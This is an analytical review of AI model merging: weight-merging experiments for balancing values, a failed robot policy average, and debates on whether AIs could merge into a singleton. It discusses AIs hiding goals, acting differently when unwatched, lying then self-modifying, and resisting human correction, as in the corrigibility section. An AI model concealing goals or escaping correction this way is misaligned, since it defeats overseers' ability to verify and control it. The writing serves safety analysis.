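The plain merge is a compromise by the lottery standard, because a lottery between its parents that matched its helpfulness would score about −1.87 for harmlessness, far below the merge's −0.01. But the helpfulness model trained on filtered data beats the plain merge on both scores without any merging, so much of the method's success comes from the data. Filtering makes the goals easier to combine by removing the cases in which they conflict, but stricter filtering also narrowed the range of compromises that merging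 could reach.

When Xu and colleagues added honesty as a third value, plain merging scored worse on all three values than training for honesty alone. The merged model scored 1.28 for helpfulness, −1.38 for harmlessness and 0.68 for honesty, while the honesty-only model scored 1.46, −0.85 and 3.80. The filtered version of the merge scored 2.62, 0.11 and 4.44.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *OrthAlign* that merging inevitably weakens each goal. They instead train a model for one goal, then train it for the next by changing the weights only in directions that barely affect the first.

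*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains separate experts for following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, then merges them and trains the result further. Its merging rule builds on TIES but gives more influence to changes in the direction that improves the expert's own value. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

| Model | Average score |
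|---|---|
| Before training for values | 41.18 |
| Kim and Lee's merge alone | 35.70 |
| Plain average of the experts | 46.36 |
| Kim and Lee's merge, then more preference training | 46.39 |
| The same, also imitating the experts | 49.02 |

On its own, the elaborate merge was worse than the original model. Its win rate on one test of open-ended requests fell from 29.8% to 0.3%, which suggests damage to its general abilities rather than a poor balance of values. Further training repaired the damage, but the model then only matched the plain average. The best result in this experiment came from adding distillation, which trained the merged model to match the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each token.

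### Two teachers, neither satisfied

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a clear failure with a simulated running robot. They wrote two artificial teachers, programs that compare pairs of movements and pick the better one. Teacher A favors fast running, and teacher B favors slower running that saves energy. The difference is only moderate, since they weight the two parts of the reward 60:40 and 40:60.

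The team trained two policies, one for each teacher, from the same starting weights, and then averaged the policies in different proportions. They scored each merged policy by both teachers' true rewards. The table shows means and standard deviations over five repetitions of the experiment.

| Share of B's policy | Teacher A's reward | Teacher B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2332.0 ± 548.9 | 1485.3 ± 359.7 |
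| 0.4 | 1029.0 ± 41.7 | 635.9 ± 27.5 |
| 0.5 | 819.6 ± 65.0 | 497.8 ± 44.1 |
| 0.6 | 896.4 ± 180.3 | 546.2 ± 119.1 |
| 0.8 | 2428.1 ± 299.1 | 1547.7 ± 195.3 |

Both rewards fall towards the middle and recover together on the other side, whereas in a compromise B's would rise as A's fell. Choosing between the policies at 0.2 and 0.8 by coin toss would give average rewards of about 2,380 for A and 1,517 for B, roughly three times the rewards at the midpoint. This looks like a loss barrier. Averaging seems to have damaged the robot's ability to run, which lowers both teachers' rewards.

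The team's main method, which trains a set of policies directly for different weightings of the two teachers, did find a good compromise. Its best policy scored 4,886 on a measure that counts the worse-off teacher's reward twice as heavily as the other's. By the same formula, the midpoint policy's average rewards give about 605. The comparison is rough because the higher figure comes from the best policy in a set.

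Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only if the models stay in one linearly connected region of weights. Frankle and colleagues copied networks before any training and found that starting from the same weights doesn't ensure this. The humanoid policies in *Rewarded soups* started from a network that had already been trained, which may be why they merged well. The two robot experiments also used different robots and rewards, so comparing them can't settle the cause.

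### What these tests measure

Two goals can differ without conflicting. Tsoi and Dönmez found that, in one set of human ratings, those for helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 2.7% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for helpfulness and brevity. Training for helpfulness and correctness together improved both at every setting. If a merged model scores well on two goals like these, that is weak evidence of a compromise, because improving one may not have required sacrificing the other.

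The scores can be misleading because they usually come from reward models. On a second dataset, with ratings by GPT-4, Tsoi and Dönmez found that every combined model scored worse than the starting model on the second goal. The models were writing very long, repetitive answers, and limiting repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, so at least part of the apparent conflict between the goals came from how the models generated text. Xu and colleagues likewise found a method that scored well with reward models but lost most comparisons judged by GPT-4.

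None of these experiments tests agents with long-term or hidden goals. The language models were rewarded for good answers to individual prompts and the robots for moving well, and the researchers chose these rewards and could measure them directly. The results show that merging can sometimes balance qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but an agent that pursues a goal over weeks raises further problems. The cake example shows that a compromise can disappear when two agents combine their choices one step at a time, and a long plan has many more steps where this could happen.

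Hidden goals would be even harder to combine or check. Suppose two agents behave identically in tests but would spend a large sum of money differently if nobody were watching. Any mixture of their outputs would also behave the same way in the tests, so people couldn't tell from them which goal it would pursue afterwards. If each agent cares about only one way of spending the money, people may also learn almost nothing about its second choice from its policy, and the mixture could miss a compromise that both agents would accept. A more informative experiment would merge two agents with known but different goals and observe the merged agent in long tasks where those goals conflict.

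## Could AI systems use merging to cooperate with one another?

Two companies that want to work together can sign contracts or merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that two AIs would face the same choice and would find merging much more attractive than companies do. His argument has five steps:

1. Trade has costs that never end. The parties have to bargain over deals and enforce them, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't.
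2. A merger avoids some of these costs.
3. Among humans, a merger brings a lasting cost of its own. The people who run the new company have their own interests, so somebody has to supervise them.
4. Two AIs could avoid that cost too. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets.
5. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. This seems much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

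Suppose trade costs two parties 10 units a year, while a merger costs 60 units to arrange and then removes that cost. Two companies should keep trading if supervising the merged company would cost 12 units a year, more than the 10 it would save. Two AIs with no supervision costs would recover the 60 units after six years. Dai concludes that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals.

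AI systems that can't merge might get the same result if each member of a group rewrote itself to adopt the same combined utility function. They would need a way to check that everyone had done so, such as having a trusted outsider supervise. Dai noticed that this process could stop when two large groups remain, because no outsider would be left to supervise the last merger.

Dai's formula averages the AIs' beliefs as well as their utilities. His example of the safe shows that two AIs can both refuse a merger on those terms, so they might need something like Critch and Russell's rule instead. The argument about costs holds under either formula.

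### Law and human control

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replies to the economist Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson expected humans to do well if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, so he wanted today's legal institutions to survive. Dai answers that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving those institutions would probably achieve little.

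This reply depends on how far the merging goes. If it stops at two groups, or if some AIs can't join, the remaining agents would still need rules for dealing with one another, though those rules might not protect humans.

Dai also concludes that corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work, may lose out to AIs that can merge. Suppose AI A accepts correction from its developers and AI B accepts it from nobody. If their joint successor obeys A's developers, they can switch off an agent that holds everything B owned. If it doesn't, A has helped to build a successor that its developers can't control, which a corrigible AI is not supposed to do. The two therefore seem unable to merge. A could still trade with B, so its disadvantage is only as large as the saving from merging instead of trading.

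In a later exchange with Ngo, Dai added that easy mergers would put pressure on humans and on AIs that share human values. They might rush to become simple utility maximisers, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it, before they understood what their utility functions should be. He also expects AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, to merge more easily.

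Ngo is more hopeful. He thinks few agents alive at any given time want their goals simplified, so they have a strong reason to agree not to compete in that way. He also thinks the universe has enough resources for many parties to gain from bargaining. Another participant doubted the argument about resources, since an agent that values every extra unit equally always wants more. But he agreed that humans may not need simpler goals, because "keep humans alive and give them their resources back later" is already a fairly simple instruction.

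### Does merging end the costs of coordination?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a related argument in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He asked why no ancient empire conquered the world, given that each conquest provided resources for the next. He argued that a pharaoh had to rely on generals, who might seize the throne, and tax officials, who might keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If coordination becomes that easy, Millidge expects much larger agents to form, as single cells once combined into animals.

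Economics and game theory usually treat agents as indivisible. Millidge points out that this assumption fails if agents can merge instead of trading. They might merge for a while and then separate, like slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse. He thinks merging could end in a singleton, which would be very hard to undo. But he doubts that a singleton formed this way would want something as arbitrary as paperclips, since minds free to stay out would join only if they could accept its values.

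The pharaoh example is about copying. A copy starts with the same goals as the original, so the two have nothing to bargain over. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that agents with different goals could merge easily. Millidge also lists merging weights, averaging checkpoints and running ensembles as ways AIs could become less distinct from one another, but none of these automatically produces an agreed utility function.

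Millidge also says coordination costs could return inside a merged agent. Light takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the next star, so distant parts of a very large mind would have to make their own decisions. They might drift from the shared goals, or start copying themselves at the expense of the whole, which he compares to cancer. These are the supervision costs that Dai's fourth step leaves out. If they exceeded 10 units a year in the earlier example, trade would again be cheaper.

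### Checking what the new agent will do

For the fifth step, Dai describes a procedure he calls secure joint construction, which he credits to Tim Freeman. Suppose A wants to prove to B that it runs a certain program. B can't rely on inspecting A, because A might show it a fake. A and B therefore jointly supervise the construction of a new machine, A′, and both watch it load the program. A then gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B now knows what A′ runs without having to find out what A was running. In a merger, the program would maximise the agreed utility function, and both A and B would hand over their assets to the new machine and shut down.

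However, B also has to be sure that A handed everything over. An AI is easy to copy, so A could leave another copy running on a computer B doesn't know about.

Ngo objects that the procedure works only if the program contains an explicit statement of its goals. If A is a neural network, B can confirm that A′ has loaded the right list of weights, but can't tell from the list what the goals of A′ are. The two parents also can't merge their utility functions if neither has one written down.

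Dai replies to this kind of objection that AIs that keep improving themselves may eventually adopt an explicit statement of their values, because it would protect those values from drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. He adds that even without utility functions, AIs could negotiate a compromise and jointly build a successor that holds it. He expects this to be much easier for them than the nearest human equivalent, which may be raising children together.

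Ngo at first doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions could compete with neural networks, but found human cases that partly support Dai. Companies come close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, which helps them raise money and buy one another. Royal marriages could unite countries because the fairly simple interests of two families represented the complicated interests of two populations. Ngo concluded that having readable goals matters more for merging than maximising expected utility.

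Readable goals can still be dishonest. Ngo points out that an agent that has lied about its goals to get a better deal may then change itself so that the lie becomes true. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of energy by Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, and each would get nothing without a deal. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, they get 50 units each. Now A rewrites itself before the talks so that its utility equals its share. The product becomes

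x × √(100 − x)

where x is A's share, and it is largest when x is about 67. The new A still wants as much energy as possible, so the change costs the old A very little and gains it 17 units. Inspection wouldn't reveal a lie, because A's new utility function is genuine.

Dai replies that the parties should bargain over each agent's real, original utility function, which they could infer from records of its training. He thinks a superintelligent AI would probably have a good idea of another AI's goals anyway. Ngo is not convinced, because the other AI can use just as much intelligence to hide its goals. Its early behaviour isn't conclusive either, since an apparent change in goals may only be better concealment. Another participant suggests that AIs might learn to reveal their internal workings to each other simultaneously, in a way that neither could fake. He compares this to the Cold War,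 when each superpower knowingly left some of the other's spies in place so that they could report that no attack was coming.

Ngo also worries that a merger puts one party in charge, as in his example of the marriage. Secure joint construction partly avoids this, because neither parent remains to dominate the other. But it gives all their power to the new agent, and if they made a mistake in building it, neither could correct it.

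The parents could reduce that risk by handing over 1% of their assets, watching what the new agent does, and then handing over more. But this would require continued monitoring and further negotiation, which merging was supposed to avoid. A patient agent might also behave well only until it held everything.

### Merged weights and merged values

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that people needn't worry yet about AIs combining into one coalition, partly because current AIs can't merge with each other. Dai objected that developers routinely merge models by manipulating their weights, and that two models can also "merge" when their owners pool their data, algorithms and computing power to train a new one. Barnett replied that he had meant merging into a single agent that pursues a combination of both agents' values, and he doubted that weight merging could reliably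 produce one. Dai then asked why one should infer much about what future agents will be able to do from the limits of current AIs.

They also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Barnett would leave the problem to smarter agents in the future, because he thinks it is neither close nor clearly inevitable. Dai asked how anyone could know that a solution would still exist once AIs were in control. He would rather hold back AI and make humans more intelligent first. But he thinks a decentralised future is about as likely to go badly as one with a singleton, and that some kind of singleton might be one of the best ways to prevent that.

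Barnett is right about current weight merging. It works best for models with a common base, but the AIs with the most to gain from merging might come from rival companies and have different architectures. Two versions of one company's model would be easier to average, though they may have fewer disagreements to settle.

A shared base doesn't guarantee a fair result either. If two AIs agree to weight their goals 60:40, averaging their networks in that ratio might not produce that balance. The merged network may serve neither goal, as happened with the running robot.

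The parents also could not easily confirm the 60:40 balance from the merged agent's behaviour. If the agent keeps the agreement in all of 3,000 independent tests, they can be about 95% confident that it would break the agreement in fewer than one case in 1,000. That rate may still be too high for an agent that makes millions of decisions. The figure also applies only to situations like those in the tests, and a test can hardly reproduce the moment when the agent first controls all its parents' assets.

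Two AI systems could train a new successor together without sharing a common base, because the successor can have any architecture. They could give one parent's goal 60% of the weight in its reward and the other's 40%. But they would have to express both goals as rewards, and training might not instil the goals they intended. They would also have to trust each other's training data, which could contain examples that subtly favour one side. So the successor's goals would be as hard to verify as those of a merged network.

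### Can one AI read and edit another's weights?

If AIs could read goals in a network's weights, they could check a successor without relying on its behaviour. They might even put an agreed goal into the successor themselves if they could write weights directly. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do some reading and writing of this kind without being allowed to train the networks it worked on.

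Honnibal (2026), one of several critics, objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the original post mixes two very different techniques. In some experiments Astra saw only a network's numbers, while in others it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights and could run the network. The table separates the main experiments on this basis and also draws on *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), which sorts the stronger evidence from the weaker.

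| Task | Size (weights) | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a policy for driving a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play three simple games | 20,000 | The rules of each game | Far ahead of a trained network in one game, slightly behind in another, well behind in the third |
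| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and 50 runs | Won 70–79% of games against a trained network of the same size |
| Improve Qwen's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma's mathematics | 270 million | Python and 50 runs | No meaningful gain |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two models | 270 million | Python, without running the models | Failed in all 4 attempts |
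| The same, with some internal activity visible | 270 million | Python and up to 16 texts to run | 3 of 3 correct |

Reading the game networks was easier than it sounds. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that each input came from one square of a grid and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". A simple chart of the largest weights shows where the player moves, and a player confined to the bottom row suggests Breakout. The skill isn't limited to the strongest models. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that a model running on a laptop gave correct answers for three of the games, after 46 to 65 minutes each.

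The result that attracted most attention was the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one version that reasoned normally and one that went round in circles. It ran the model on all eight, averaged the model's internal activity over each kind, and took the difference as a "loop direction", u. It then changed the columns w of certain weight matrices:

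new w = w − α × (uᵀw) × u

Here uᵀw is how strongly a column pushes the model towards looping, and α sets the strength of the edit. Setting α = 1 removes the push. Astra chose α = 6, which turns a push of 0.2 towards looping into a push of 1.0 away from it. It edited 64 columns in each of two layers, about 0.016% of the model's weights. The share of answers to one mathematics test that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the model also got much better at following instructions.

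The edit let Qwen use mathematical skill it already had. Gemma rarely loops, so it had no similar fault to repair. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026), the original Qwen scored 44% on the same test when the researcher Carlos Toledo switched off its reasoning mode and used other recommended settings. His result isn't exactly comparable with Astra's 48.1% because the settings differed, but it shows that the starting score of 7.9% understated the model's ability.

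Several critics argue that the method was familiar. Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps, and that normal training remains the best way to change a model. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They credit Astra with the choice to use short invented texts, which gave a more effective direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right columns and strength with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes. Using Astra's direction, the resulting edit scored 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights.

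The critics are persuasive about novelty, but two AIs that want to merge only need a method that works, whether or not it is new. AIs can now carry out this kind of repair themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited itself, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself without seeing the original weights. Smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, broke when they tried to edit themselves.

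These repairs relied on feedback that a merger of goals would lack. Astra could see whether Qwen was looping and whether its answers were right, and Fan and colleagues gave their model graded answers. Two AIs checking a successor would have no set of correct answers to show them what it will do once it controls their assets.

Another approach is to write a network from scratch, as Astra did. Maier explains that Astra first designed a method, such as working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. Two AIs could in principle agree on a readable program and turn it into a network in the same way, which would answer Ngo's objection about unreadable goals. But so far the technique has worked only for simple games and small-board Go, and nobody knows how to write such a program for an agent that acts in the wider world.

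The sycophancy test comes closest to what the parents of a merged agent would need, because sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a disposition rather than a skill. Astra couldn't find it from the weights alone, but succeeded when it could see which words the models attended to in texts it had chosen. Two AIs supervising a joint construction could allow each other the same access. However, random guessing would get three such choices right one time in eight. Astra also knew which trait to look for and that one model in each pair had it, whereas parents checking their successor for a hidden goal might not know what the goal was or whether it existed.
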